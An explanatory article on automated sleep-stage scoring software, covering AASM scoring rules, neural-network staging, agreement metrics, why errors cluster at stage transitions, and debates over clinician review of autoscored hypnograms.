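# Automated sleep scoring at stage transitions: why it makes errors and when clinics can rely on it

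## How people and software score a night of sleep

Automated sleep scoring, or autoscoring, is the use of software to assign a sleep stage to every 30 seconds of an overnight recording. Sleep clinics use the stages when they diagnose disorders such as narcolepsy, insomnia and sleep apnoea, and trained people have scored recordings by eye for more than half a century. Scoring a single night this way takes two to three hours, according to *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights of normal sleep* (2026), a test of one autoscoring program. Software now agrees with a human scorer on most of the night. Its errors are concentrated where the sleeper passes from one stage to another, and clinics have to decide how much those errors matter before they rely on the result. The scoring rules partly explain the errors, because the software learns from labels that people produced by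 following those rules.

### From paper pages to 30-second epochs

The overnight recording is a polysomnogram, and the test is polysomnography (PSG). *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice* (Tripathi, 2008) restated for working laboratories the rules that the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) had published the year before. Staging relies on three kinds of signal. Scalp electrodes record brain waves (the electroencephalogram, EEG) from at least three places, at the front, centre and back of the head. An electrode beside each eye records eye movements (the electro-oculogram, EOG), and electrodes on the chin record muscle tone (the electromyogram, EMG). Other sensors track airflow, breathing effort, blood oxygen, heartbeat and leg movements, mainly to count breathing and movement events.

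A scorer divides the record into consecutive 30-second epochs and gives each epoch one stage. The length dates from recording on chart paper. Rechtschaffen and Kales (1968), who edited the first standard manual, *A Manual of Standardized Terminology, Techniques and Scoring System for Sleep Stages*, wanted an interval short enough to capture brief stage changes and long enough to keep the work manageable. They chose one page as convenient for most investigators. A page was 300 mm wide, so it held 30 seconds at a paper speed of 10 mm per second and 20 seconds at 15 mm per second. A sleep researcher writing for EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, recalled nights that filled 840 to 960 pages. An AASM task force kept the 30-second epoch when it rewrote the rules, as Silber, Ancoli-Israel and colleagues reported in *The visual scoring of sleep in adults* (2007).

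Sleep can change stage partway through a 30-second epoch. In *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs* (2025), Follin, Christensen and colleagues had one experienced scorer label 48,000 five-second pieces from 100 recordings, 38 of them from people with narcolepsy. The scorer found 1.70 stage changes per minute, compared with 0.21 in the ordinary 30-second scoring of the same material. The share of N3 (deep sleep) was 15.4%, down from 25.2% in the 30-second scoring. Some of that drop probably comes from the N3 threshold, explained below, under which a few seconds of deep sleep can make a whole epoch count as N3.

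### The signs of each stage

The AASM recognises wake (W), light sleep (N1 and N2), deep sleep (N3) and rapid eye movement sleep (REM, scored as R). Each stage has its own signs in the three signals.

| Stage | Brain waves | Eyes | Chin muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Alpha rhythm (8–13 cycles per second, or Hz) at the back of the head | Blinks, reading movements, rapid movements | Normal or high tone |
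| N1 | Low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity, mostly 4–7 Hz; sometimes vertex sharp waves | Slow, rolling movements | Usually lower than in relaxed wakefulness |
| N2 | The same low background, with K complexes or sleep spindles | No defining sign | Intermediate tone |
| N3 | Slow waves of 0.5–2 Hz, larger than 75 microvolts from peak to peak | Typically still | Low tone |
| REM | Low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity; sometimes saw-tooth waves | Rapid, irregular movements | Lowest tone of the night |

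A K complex is a sharp negative wave followed immediately by a positive one, lasting at least half a second in total. A sleep spindle is a burst of 11–16 Hz waves that also lasts at least half a second. Both stand out from the background but are brief, so the EEG can look much like N1 for most of an N2 epoch. The EEG of REM sleep also looks like N1, and scorers tell the two apart mostly by eye movements and chin muscle tone.

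A healthy sleeper usually goes from W through N1 and N2 to N3, then into REM sleep, and repeats the cycle about every 90 minutes, three to five times a night. Malafeev, Laptev and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Human Sleep Stage Scoring Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe this pattern and the hypnogram, a plot of the stage of every epoch in order. Some stages are much more common than others. Across 50 home recordings, Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023), in *Multicentre sleep-stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, found N2 in 43.4% of epochs and N1 in 6.8%.

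### What the rules do at a boundary

An epoch can contain two or three stages. The scorer assigns the one that fills the largest part of it. A 2025 review, *Polysomnography in Transition*, gives the example of an epoch with 15 seconds of N2, 10 seconds of N1 and 5 seconds of REM. The scorer writes N2, and the hypnogram doesn't show the N1 or REM. For exact ties, scorers in the Sleep Heart Health Study, a large American study of sleep and heart disease, had a further rule that depended on the stage of another epoch.

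N3 is the big exception to the largest-part rule. A scorer assigns it when slow waves occupy at least 20% of the epoch, which is 6 seconds out of 30, even if the other 24 look like N2. With only 5 seconds of slow waves, the same epoch is N2, so a scorer working by eye has to tell 5 seconds from 6. Rechtschaffen and Kales used the same 20% threshold for what was then stage 3, and expected scorers to measure wave by wave only in borderline epochs like these.

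Spindles and K complexes are short and can be minutes apart, so the scoring rules let N2 continue between them. According to Tripathi, N2 begins with an epoch if a spindle, or a K complex that does not accompany an arousal, falls in the first half of that epoch or the last half of the one before. (An arousal is an abrupt shift in EEG frequency that lasts at least 3 seconds and follows at least 10 seconds of stable sleep.) The scorer then keeps assigning N2, even to epochs with no spindle or K complex, until there is W, N3, REM, an arousal, or a large body movement followed by slow eye movements. After an arousal, the scorer returns to N1 until the next spindle or K complex.

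The 1968 manual limited how long stage 2 could continue between spindles. If 3 minutes or more passed, scorers had to mark the whole interval as stage 1, though the editors admitted that the 3-minute figure was arbitrary. Tripathi's version of the AASM rules has no such limit. A scorer in the 1970s would therefore have marked a quiet 5-minute gap between two spindles, with no arousal in it, as stage 1, while a scorer today would mark the same gap as N2.

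REM sleep continues in much the same way. To start scoring it, a scorer needs to see low-amplitude EEG, low chin tone and rapid eye movements together. Later epochs stay REM without any eye movements, as long as the chin tone stays low and no spindle or K complex appears. In 2020 the AASM changed its rules so that, in one situation, N1 continues until there is evidence for another stage (*Summary of Updates in v2.6*, 2020).

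In a few cases, a scorer has to read ahead to label an epoch. If a sleeper in definite N2 already has minimal chin tone and later enters definite REM sleep, the epochs in between count as REM if they contain no spindles or K complexes, even though the eyes have not yet moved. When a body movement hides more than half of an epoch, the epoch takes the stage of the next one, unless it contains any alpha rhythm or is next to a W epoch.

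The stage of one epoch depends in part on its neighbours, by design. Rechtschaffen and Kales warned in 1968 that their epoch-by-epoch method did not mean that each epoch should be "considered in isolation". Every revision since has kept this principle. Version 3 of the AASM manual, which accredited sleep facilities had to adopt by the end of 2023, changed little in adult staging. AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023) lists a new name for the alpha rhythm and a note on recognising slow waves.

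### Ten epochs, from wake to N2

Here is an invented five-minute stretch in which someone falls asleep, scored by these rules. "Mixed EEG" stands for the low-amplitude, mixed-frequency background.

| Epoch | What the recording shows | Stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha rhythm throughout, blinks | W | Alpha fills more than half |
| 2 | 20 s of alpha, then 10 s of mixed EEG | W | Alpha still fills more than half |
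| 3 | 10 s of alpha, then 20 s of mixed EEG | N1 | Mixed EEG fills more than half |
| 4 | Mixed EEG, slow eye movements | N1 | Signs of N1 throughout |
| 5 | Mixed EEG, one spindle at second 22 | N1 | Spindle in the last half, so N2 starts with the next epoch |
| 6 | Mixed EEG only | N2 | Spindle in the last half of epoch 5 |
| 7 | Mixed EEG only | N2 | N2 continues |
| 8 | Arousal at second 4, then mixed EEG and slow eye movements | N1 | The arousal ended N2 |
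| 9 | Mixed EEG, K complex at second 6 | N2 | K complex in the first half |
| 10 | Mixed EEG, a spindle, 5 s of slow waves | N2 | Slow waves fill 17%, short of 20% |

Epoch 7 shows the effect of context best. It contains only mixed EEG, and a scorer who saw just those 30 seconds could reasonably call it N1. It is N2 because a spindle occurred 38 seconds before it began. Small differences within an epoch can also change its score. Epoch 5 would have been N2 if that spindle had come at second 12 instead of second 22, and epoch 10 would have been N3 with one more second of slow waves.

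A transition epoch is one whose stage differs from that of the epoch before or after it, although studies vary in the exact definition. All other epochs are stable. If the sleeper was awake before this stretch and stayed in N2 after it, epochs 1, 4 and 10 are stable and the other seven are transition epochs. Stages change much less often than this during most of the night.

### Signal in, five probabilities out

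Malafeev and colleagues trace the first attempts at automatic staging to 1969, a year after the first scoring manual. Most current programs are neural networks. They generally use the recorded signals to compute a probability for each of the five stages in each epoch, then output the most probable stage.

Sleep-CAM is simple enough to follow from end to end. Horie, Ota and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism*. Its input is the EEG, EOG and chin EMG of a single epoch. For each kind of signal a separate block of the network slides short filters along the trace, and in training these filters come to respond to useful wave shapes. A further layer turns the responses into a score for every stage at every moment. The network averages each stage's scores over the 30 seconds, which leaves five numbers, and a function by the name of softmax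 converts them into probabilities:

p(stage) = e^(score of that stage) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all five stages

For example, if the average scores were 0 for W, 2.0 for N1, 2.3 for N2, −1 for N3 and 0.5 for REM, the probabilities would be about 0.05, 0.36, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.08. The program would output N2 with a confidence (the probability of the chosen stage) of 0.49. An ordinary hypnogram would show this epoch the same way as an N2 epoch with a confidence of 0.99. Some programs also report all five probabilities for every epoch, in a display called a hypnodensity.

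Developers train such a network on many epochs, each labeled with the stage an expert assigned, instead of programming the AASM rules into it. They adjust its internal weights to reduce a penalty equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the expert's stage. In the example, the penalty is about 0.71 if the expert scored N2 and 1.01 if the expert scored N1. The network therefore also learns the expert's habits, including how the expert handles boundary cases.

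Horie and colleagues found that Sleep-CAM agreed with expert scoring on 86.9% of epochs over 109 nights. Sleep-CAM works from one epoch at a time, so it cannot apply the continuation rules. They accepted this limitation in order to show which parts of the signal had led to each decision. Other designs take in many epochs at once. U-Sleep, the network that Follin and colleagues adapted, was trained on stretches of 17.5 minutes.

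### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

To judge a program, researchers compare its hypnogram with a reference scoring, which is the work of one human scorer or the majority choice of several. Accuracy is the share of epochs in which the two agree. Take 100 invented epochs, with the human's stages in the rows and the software's in the columns:

| | Software: W | Software: N1 | Software: N2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
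| Human: W | 18 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Human: N1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Human: N2 | 0 | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 18 + 4 + 65 = 87 epochs, an accuracy of 0.87. That figure flatters the software, because two scorers who assigned stages at random in these proportions would often agree as well. The agreement expected by chance is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.54. Cohen's kappa removes it:

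kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.87 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A program that scored every epoch as N2 would have an accuracy of 0.70 here but a kappa of 0.

Even kappa can be high when agreement on one stage is poor, because it is a single figure for the whole night. In this example, the software matched only 4 of the human's 10 N1 epochs. Many studies therefore add an F1 score for each stage, which is twice the number of epochs that both the human and the software gave that stage, divided by the human's count plus the software's count. F1 is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, for N1 and 130 ÷ 140, or 0.93, for N2.

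The guidance for users of SomnoBot, a free autoscoring tool from a German university, describes kappas of 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement and higher kappas as near-perfect. Human scorers do not reach near-perfect agreement with each other on this scale. The ten scorers whom Nikkonen and colleagues compared had an overall kappa of 0.71, calculated with a version of the formula for more than two scorers. Kappas from different studies may not be comparable, because kappa depends on the recordings, including how much of them is easy to score. Nikkonen and colleagues cut the long stretches of W from the beginning and end of each night because they are easy to score and would have inflated the agreement on W.

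### The numbers a clinician reads off

Doctors mostly look at a handful of totals and intervals that the hypnogram yields. Tripathi's definitions of the main ones are these:

- Total sleep time: the minutes in any stage except W.
- Sleep latency: the time from lights out to the first epoch of any sleep stage.
- REM latency: the time from that first epoch of sleep to the first epoch of REM.
- Wake after sleep onset: the minutes of W between the first epoch of sleep and lights on.

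Sleep reports usually list the minutes spent in each stage and the sleep efficiency, which is total sleep time as a percentage of the time between lights out and lights on.

If the lights went out at the start of epoch 1 in the example, sleep latency is 1 minute, because epoch 3 is the first that is not W. By the end of epoch 10 the sleeper has had 4 minutes of sleep, 2 minutes each of N1 and N2, with no wake after sleep onset. If the first REM epoch is epoch 183, it begins 91 minutes after lights out, and REM latency, counted from sleep onset, is 90 minutes. Relabelling one epoch changes total sleep time by at most half a minute. But each latency depends on which epoch the scorer or the program labels as the first of a stage, and that epoch is always a transition epoch.

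## Where the errors fall

Autoscoring software makes mistakes several times more often near a change of sleep stage than in the middle of a long run of one stage. Researchers agree on this even when they disagree about what the mistakes mean for patients. The share of all mistakes that occur near a change is harder to determine, because it depends on how many epochs count as "near".

### Accuracy near a stage change and away from one

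Vallat and Walker (2021) measured this gap in *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging*, which introduced the free program YASA. For each epoch, YASA calculates features of one EEG, one EOG and one chin EMG channel, such as signal strength in each frequency band. It also averages these features over the surrounding minutes. It passes all these values to 500 decision trees, trained on 3,163 nights, which together produce a probability for each stage.

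YASA then scored 75 nights from two collections not used in its training. Twenty-five were from healthy adults and 50 were from patients with obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Five technicians had scored every night, and their consensus was the reference. YASA matched it on 91.2% of stable epochs and 69.0% of transition epochs.

Vallat and Walker define transition epochs broadly, counting any epoch with a stage change in the human scoring within 1.5 minutes before or after it. An isolated change from N2 to N3 therefore produces six transition epochs, three on each side, though only two of them touch the change.

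On another 585 nights, from six American research collections, YASA scored 94.1% of stable epochs and 69.2% of transition epochs correctly. It had trained on other nights from the same collections, which may explain why it did better there on stable epochs. It did hardly any better on transition epochs.

Other programs show a gap of similar size under different definitions. *A two-branch trade-off neural network for balanced scoring sleep stages* describes a network that reads five epochs at a time. Its developers tested it on Sleep Heart Health Study recordings using the strict definition, which counts only the epochs directly beside a stage change as transition epochs. The network scored 91.6% of 472,658 stable epochs and 73.7% of 113,240 transition epochs correctly. Kappa was 0.88 for stable epochs and 0.65 for transition epochs.

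The gap remains even in a network designed around transitions. *SleepTNet* (Saowapark and Jirakittayakorn, 2026) describes a network built around components that detect transition epochs. On recordings from Massachusetts General Hospital, it scored 62.1% on transition epochs and 87.0% on the rest.

*Validation of 'Somnivore', a Machine Learning Algorithm for Automated Scoring* reports how the program's developers measured the effect of stage transitions in 52 human recordings. They deleted the first and last epoch of every unbroken run of one stage, which removed 24.6% of all epochs. The program's overall agreement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.85 to 0.92, and every stage improved. N1 rose from 0.57 to 0.70 but still had the lowest score. Only runs of at least three epochs leave anything to score after this deletion, so N1 is hard to recognise even when the sleeper stays in it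 for a while.

### What share of all errors this makes

An error rate of 31% near transitions doesn't mean that most errors are there, because most epochs are somewhere else. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a night has 1,000 epochs and that 150 of them (15%) are transition epochs. At the accuracies Vallat and Walker measured on their 75 nights, the expected errors are:

- transition epochs: 150 × 0.3105 = 46.6 errors
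- stable epochs: 850 × 0.088 = 74.8 errors

Transition epochs are 3.5 times as likely to be wrong as stable epochs, but they account for only 46.6 of the 121.4 errors, or about 38%. At these error rates, they would account for half of all errors only if they made up 22% of the night.

The 15% is an assumption, and real recordings seem to have more transition epochs than that. The paper on the two-branch network includes a count of transition epochs, so the share of errors at transitions can be calculated without assuming a figure. For Saowapark and Jirakittayakorn, and for Vallat and Walker, the share of transition epochs can be calculated from the published accuracies, because overall accuracy is the average of the stable and transition accuracies, weighted by the number of epochs of each kind.

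| Test | Transition epochs, % of all | Error rate, transition | Error rate, stable | Errors in transition epochs, % of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 15 (assumed) | 31.0% | 8.8% | 38 |
| *A two-branch trade-off neural network for balanced scoring sleep stages* | 19 (counted) | 26.3% | 8.4% | 43 |
| Saowapark and Jirakittayakorn | 23 (inferred) | 37.9% | 13.0% | 46 |
| Vallat and Walker, 75 nights | 28 (inferred) | 31.0% | 8.8% | 57 |
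| Vallat and Walker, 585 nights | 27 (inferred) | 30.8% | 5.9% | 65 |

The Sleep Heart Health Study row has the most reliable figures. Under the strict definition, transition epochs made up a fifth of all epochs and contained a little over two fifths of the errors. Errors were clearly concentrated there, but most of that network's errors were in epochs that had the same stage as both neighbours.

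Vallat and Walker's rows are rougher because their overall accuracies are medians across nights, while their stable and transition accuracies are means. The inferred share of epochs near a transition, 27% or 28%, also looks low for a window of three epochs on each side. In the 585 nights, the human scoring changed stage at about 11% of epochs. If those changes fell at random, about half of all epochs would be within 1.5 minutes of one. If the changes cluster, the share would be lower, but 35% or 40% would not be surprising. The share of errors near transitions would then be higher than the table shows.

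The network *MultiScaleSleepNet* made a higher share of its errors, 65%, at stage boundaries when its developers tested it on stretches of 100 to 300 consecutive epochs. This is similar to the highest figures in the table, but the share depends on how widely a boundary is defined and how many epochs fall within one. If half the epochs in those stretches were near a stage change, 65% would mean little.

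### Six networks that fail on the same epochs

The same problem appears in a very different test. Phan, Mertins and Baumert (2021), in *Pediatric Automatic Sleep Staging*, compared six neural networks on recordings of children screened for sleep apnoea. They trained the networks on 440 recordings and examined the errors on 776 recordings of other children. The networks differed in their inputs and internal design, but each read a sequence of epochs and assigned a stage to every epoch.

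The six networks' scores matched one another more closely than any of them matched the human scorer's. When the networks had only an EEG channel, more than half of each network's errors were on epochs that all six got wrong. With an EOG channel added, this share fell to slightly under half.

Phan and colleagues then measured how far each common error was from the nearest stage change. More than 60% of the common errors were within four epochs of a change with EEG alone, and 55% were with EEG and EOG. Around 20% were right next to a change, in epochs they labelled rapid-transition. At equal distances, the networks made more errors before a transition than after it, a difference that did not appear in an earlier analysis of one of these networks on adults.

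Four epochs on each side is a four-minute zone around every stage change, and Phan and colleagues do not give the share of all epochs that lie inside it. The figure can't be read without that share. A rough estimate is possible from how often the stage changes. An epoch is within four epochs of a change if a change occurs at any of the eight nearest epoch boundaries, four before it and four after. If changes fell at random at 11% of boundaries, the rate in Vallat and Walker's 585 nights, the share would be

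1 − (1 − 0.11)^8 ≈ 0.61

That would put 61% of all epochs within four epochs of a change, the same share as for common errors. If so, the errors would not be concentrated near transitions.

But the 11% is probably too high for these children. Only 100 of the 585 nights came from the trial that supplied Phan's recordings, and many of the others came from older adults, whose sleep tends to be more broken. At a rate of 7%, the same calculation gives 44%, and bunching would lower that further. The rate in the 30-second scoring by Follin and colleagues is also about 11% of epochs, but many of their recordings were from people with narcolepsy, whose sleep is often fragmented too.

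A comparison within the study that needs no base rate is better evidence of the clustering. Phan and colleagues ran the same distance analysis on the errors that at least one network avoided. A smaller percentage of these lay within four epochs of a transition, and a much smaller percentage were rapid-transition epochs. The epochs that every network misscored were therefore closer to stage changes than those that only some networks misscored. The 55% and 60% figures alone are weak evidence for the pattern, and the accuracy splits in the table above are much stronger.

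### Which stages the software confuses

Near a boundary between two stages, most errors should confuse those two stages. The largest recent confusion matrix for YASA comes from *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights of normal sleep*, which covers 483 nights of sleep from 75 healthy adults aged 18 to 29. One technician with more than ten years of experience scored every night. Each row below shows how YASA scored the epochs that the technician assigned to one stage.

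| Technician's stage | YASA: W | YASA: N1 | YASA: N2 | YASA: N3 | YASA: REM | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80.8% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 38,322 |
| N1 | 12.9% | 41.4% | 25.9% | 0.6% | 19.3% | 10,722 |
| N2 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 85.2% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 196,892 |
| N3 | 1.1% | <0.1% | 12.0% | 86.7% | 0.2% | 101,303 |
| REM | 1.4% | 3.4% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 80.7% | 83,553 |

N1 stands out. YASA got 41% of N1 epochs right, labelled 26% of them N2 and 19% REM. The study's authors accordingly name N1 as the primary source of error. By rate that is true, but by number it isn't. The technician scored only 10,722 epochs as N1, and YASA's mistakes on them come to 6,280 of its 72,495 errors, or 9%. Adding the epochs that YASA wrongly labelled N1 raises the share of errors involving N1 to 25%. Counting errors in both directions for each pair of stages gives a different order of importance:

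| Pair of stages | Epochs confused | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| N2 and N3 | 22,655 | 31% |
| N2 and REM | 21,825 | 30% |
| N1 and N2 | 8,088 | 11% |
| W and N2 | 6,030 | 8% |
| N1 and REM | 4,943 | 7% |
| W and N1 | 4,816 | 7% |
| All other pairs | 4,138 | 6% |

N2 is in each of the four pairs of stages confused most often, partly because it is the most common stage. Confusions between N3 and REM, which look quite different and seldom follow each other directly, make up about half a percent of the errors, and confusions between N1 and N3 make up less.

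This ordering could come from errors at stage transitions, since sleepers often pass between N2 and N3 and between N2 and REM. It could also come from resemblance between stages alone. N2 without spindles or K complexes looks much like REM at any point in the night, and a sleeper can stay near the N3 threshold for ten minutes. The matrix doesn't record when errors occur, so it can't be used to separate these causes.

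Programs also differ in the direction in which they confuse N2 and N3. *Signal Quality Screening and Automated Sleep Stage Agreement in Home EEG* (Parry and Briganti, 2026) compared two programs' scoring of recordings from a forehead EEG headband worn at home with human scoring of full PSG from the same nights. In the 74 recordings with adequate signal, YASA labelled 35% of N3 epochs as N2, while Dreamento labelled 37% of N2 epochs as N3. Agreement with human scoring was poor for both, with a mean kappa of 0.45 for YASA and 0.37 for Dreamento, probably in large part because the electrodes were on the forehead. In the 2026 laboratory study, the two errors were almost equally common, with 12,139 N3 epochs labelled N2 and 10,516 N2 epochs labelled N3.

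Programs most often mislabel N1 as N2, but their second most common error varies. On Vallat and Walker's 585 nights, YASA labelled 27.5% of N1 epochs as N2. *SleepEffFormer* (2026), a network that uses a single EEG channel, labelled 32% of N1 epochs as N2 and 15% as wake, whereas YASA's second most common error for N1 in the young adults was REM. When YASA chose the wrong stage on the 585 nights, its second choice was correct about 76% of the time.

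### Short nights and broken nights

The 2026 study had the same people sleep under two schedules. On normal nights they spent nine hours in bed, from 10 pm to 7 am, and on restricted nights five and a half, from 1:30 am. Mean agreement per night between YASA and the technician was 83.7% on normal nights and 81.5% on restricted ones. Two points is a small drop, but it was uneven across the stages:

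| Technician's stage | YASA correct, normal nights | YASA correct, restricted nights |
|---|---|---|
| W | 80.5% | 76.8% |
| N1 | 44.1% | 26.2% |
| N2 | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| N3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| REM | 83.0% | 73.9% |

Nearly all the lost REM became N2. YASA labelled 11% of REM epochs as N2 on normal nights and 22% on restricted nights.

Transitions alone probably don't explain why YASA scored so much REM as N2 on restricted nights. It did so for 6,082 epochs, or about 30 a night. Five and a half hours allows three or four sleep cycles, so perhaps four REM periods. Even if YASA had misscored the first three and last three epochs of each period, that would be only 24 errors a night. Arousals may have split some REM periods and so added transitions, but YASA more likely missed whole stretches of REM on some nights. The variation between nights supports this, because on some nights YASA matched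 none of the technician's REM epochs.

This kind of error is a different problem from a boundary that is off by an epoch or two. The study suggests that short nights give the algorithm less data to average over, and that its training material may contain few such nights. The study did not test either explanation.

In Vallat and Walker's data, however, the percentage of stage transitions in a night does predict how well YASA scores it. They modeled YASA's accuracy on each of the 585 nights using the sleeper's age, sex, race and diagnoses, the length of the recording, the percentage of each stage and the percentage of stage transitions. The percentage of N1 and the percentage of transitions were the two strongest predictors, together accounting for 40% of the total importance. Age, sex, race and the diagnoses of insomnia, depression, diabetes and hypertension together accounted for about 10%.

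For clinics, this matters most in sleep apnoea, where breathing pauses often end in arousals that break up sleep. In the 585 nights, people with more breathing events per hour had more stage transitions (a correlation of 0.43) and lower scoring accuracy (−0.29). The two-branch network's accuracy also fell with severity in the Sleep Heart Health Study, from 89.3% in people without apnoea to 88.3% in mild to moderate cases and 86.6% in severe ones. The decline is modest, but people with severe apnoea are among those a sleep clinic most needs to assess.

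*CSPT-SleepNet* examines the hypnogram of one night from Sleep-EDF-20, a public benchmark, on which the network scored 88% of epochs correctly. Over an 800-epoch segment, the network reproduced most of the long runs of W, N2 and REM. Its errors were concentrated where a stage was brief, where stages changed several times in quick succession, and where the sleeper alternated between N1 and N2. In one enlarged passage, it correctly scored a long REM period and a later long N2 period, but made errors on a spell of W and some short N1 and N2 episodes between them. *Stage Prototypes for Transition-Aware Temporal Modeling in Single-Channel Sleep Staging*, which presents another recent network, SleepTSP, also reports that errors on this benchmark were concentrated near transitions.

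## Four views of what these errors mean

If a program labels an epoch N2 with a confidence of only 0.49 and the technologist scored it N1, an accuracy test counts an error. The people who build, study and use autoscoring software disagree about what kind of error this is, and some doubt that it is an error at all. It could be a second defensible reading of the same signals, or a fault in the network. The main professional body in sleep medicine cares more about who is responsible for the final report. Another group of researchers would use the low probability to decide which epochs a person should check.

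### Experts disagree with each other too

*Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (Bakker, Ross and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for blaming human disagreement. Six of the nine authors worked for Philips, which makes Somnolyzer, the program they tested. Between 6 and 12 technologists scored each recording, and on most epochs at least one dissented. The authors argue that when trained experts split over an epoch, any stage those experts chose is acceptable, so one person's hypnogram cannot serve as the truth. The majority is a better reference, and Somnolyzer agreed with it more closely than individual scorers did (a kappa of 0.78 against 0.69 in the largest collection). They conclude that a physician can interpret the program's output without anyone adjusting the stages first.

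They would also change what the software reports, so that a boundary epoch would not have to be simply right or wrong. Suppose that each of ten consecutive epochs has a 0.6 probability of N3 and a 0.4 probability of N2. A hypnogram shows 5 minutes of N3, but adding up the probabilities gives 3 minutes of N3 and 2 minutes of N2, which is also the average a group of scorers would produce if they split 60 to 40. Sleep latency would run to the first epoch with a probability of sleep above 0.5.

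Researchers with no product to sell have made similar points. In their study of children's recordings, Phan and colleagues called the manual labels of epochs right beside a stage change highly subjective. In *SleepTransformer*, Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) examined one apparent error by their network. The human scorer had gone from N3 to N1 to N2, and the network had labelled the N1 epoch N3. They found slow waves and a large K complex in that epoch, and argued that the sleeper had more likely passed straight from N3 to N2. This is one epoch, judged by the network's own developers, but it shows how a test can count as the program's error what may be the scorer's.

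*Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* makes a related claim. It tested a commercial program on patients with suspected sleep disorders and had experts review the program's scoring. The study found that a thorough review of the staging was of only marginal use, but it recommended an extensive review of arousals and some breathing events.

In *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice*, Bechny, Monachino and colleagues (2023) draw the opposite conclusion from disagreement among experts. They argue that because scorers interpret the rules differently, software that learns from their labels cannot get much beyond 80% accuracy. The physician responsible for the patient must therefore review its hypnograms thoroughly and bring them into line with that physician's own "scoring taste", whereas Bakker and colleagues want the software to match the group of scorers.

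Software can exceed the 80% ceiling because it can agree with each human scorer more often than the scorers agree with each other. Suppose that two scorers each choose the majority's stage on 87% of epochs, and that their departures from it are independent. They will agree with each other on about 0.87 × 0.87 = 76% of epochs, or slightly more if they sometimes choose the same minority stage. A program that always gave the majority's stage would agree with each of them on 87%. Disagreement between people therefore limits how well software can match any one person, but it limits agreement with the majority much less.

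### Part of the error belongs to the networks

Developers of transition-aware networks accept that boundary epochs are hard to score, but think software still makes poor use of the evidence. *TransSleep* (Phyo, Ko and colleagues, 2022), a government-funded project at Korea University, attributes part of the problem to how earlier networks were trained. Those networks also used neighbouring epochs, but their training didn't indicate where the transitions were or which stages were easy to confuse.

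TransSleep's training therefore includes two extra tasks. In one, the network assigns stage probabilities to each epoch on its own, and it uses them to adjust how it represents that epoch before it looks at the neighbours. In the other, it reads 25 epochs together and predicts which of them differ in stage from the epoch before or after. Training minimises a combined penalty:

total penalty = staging penalty + 2 × single-epoch penalty + 0.2 × transition penalty

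With the two tasks, the network's error rate fell from 37.8% to 35.7% on transition epochs and from 11.3% to 10.4% on stable epochs. These are relative reductions of about 6% and 8%, so tasks meant for transitions helped at least as much away from them. According to the caption, the figures come from a single sleeper, which makes them weak evidence either way.

More recent developers make the same diagnosis. *SWINSleepNet* (2026) describes correction from context as essential for epochs near transitions, because such an epoch may not contain enough evidence on its own. *StageGuard* (2026) targets two faults that its developers consider common in current networks: stage changes that rarely occur in normal sleep, and hypnograms broken into too many short pieces. They measure the first by dividing the number of rare changes by the number of pairs of neighbouring epochs. They consider a program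 with a high rate inconsistent with normal sleep physiology, however accurate it is.

That measure is useful in the dispute about human labels because it can be calculated without anyone scoring the recording. If a program moves between stages in ways that sleepers hardly ever do, disagreement among experts is a poor explanation. The measure is harder to interpret in patients, since disturbed sleep can contain real transitions that are rare in healthy people.

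These developers have an interest in showing that a new design beats the old ones, and some results from their own field count against their view. *Rethinking Random Transformers as Adaptive Sequence Smoothers for Sleep Staging* (2026) accepts that a network needs context near an ambiguous boundary, but reports that longer context often brings little or no gain. Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues tried sequences of 11 to 51 epochs for SleepTransformer and got the best results with 21. Phan and colleagues found that combining several networks did not help with some of the epochs that all six had missed in the children's recordings. Either the networks share a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, or the signals in those epochs do not determine the human's label.

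### A clinician has to answer for the result

The AASM's position does not depend on why the software makes errors. The academy writes the scoring rules and represents sleep clinicians, whose work autoscoring would change. Its artificial intelligence committee also works on a certification programme for autoscoring software, according to the AASM's *Artificial Intelligence in Sleep Medicine* page. The academy therefore has an interest in both its members' role and the software's adoption.

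Goldstein, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in sleep medicine*, set out the academy's first position. They thought overnight recordings were well suited to analysis by AI and expected it to make laboratories more efficient. But they wrote that the aim should be to "augment, not replace, expert evaluation of sleep data", mainly because the clinician, not the software, is responsible for the patient's diagnosis. They also warned that a program can learn existing inequities from its training data, such as the unequal evaluation of men and women for breathing disorders in sleep.

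They wanted manufacturers to disclose which patients a program was for, who was in the development data, how it handled artefacts, and what sampling rates and filters it was designed to use. They asked for tests on independent recordings from the kind of patients the program would be used on, with public results and performance comparable to the agreement among expert scorers. They said manufacturers should then help each sleep centre evaluate the software in its own laboratory.

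The 2020 position left more room for unreviewed staging than "augment, not replace" suggests. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that once a centre had confidence in a program's reliability, it could consider using it without review by a technologist, the person who normally scores the recording. They still expected a physician to do a full review, and a technologist to rescore part or all of the night where necessary. They did not specify whether the physician has to look at every epoch. If not, a good deal of staging could go without an epoch-by-epoch check by any person under the academy's position.

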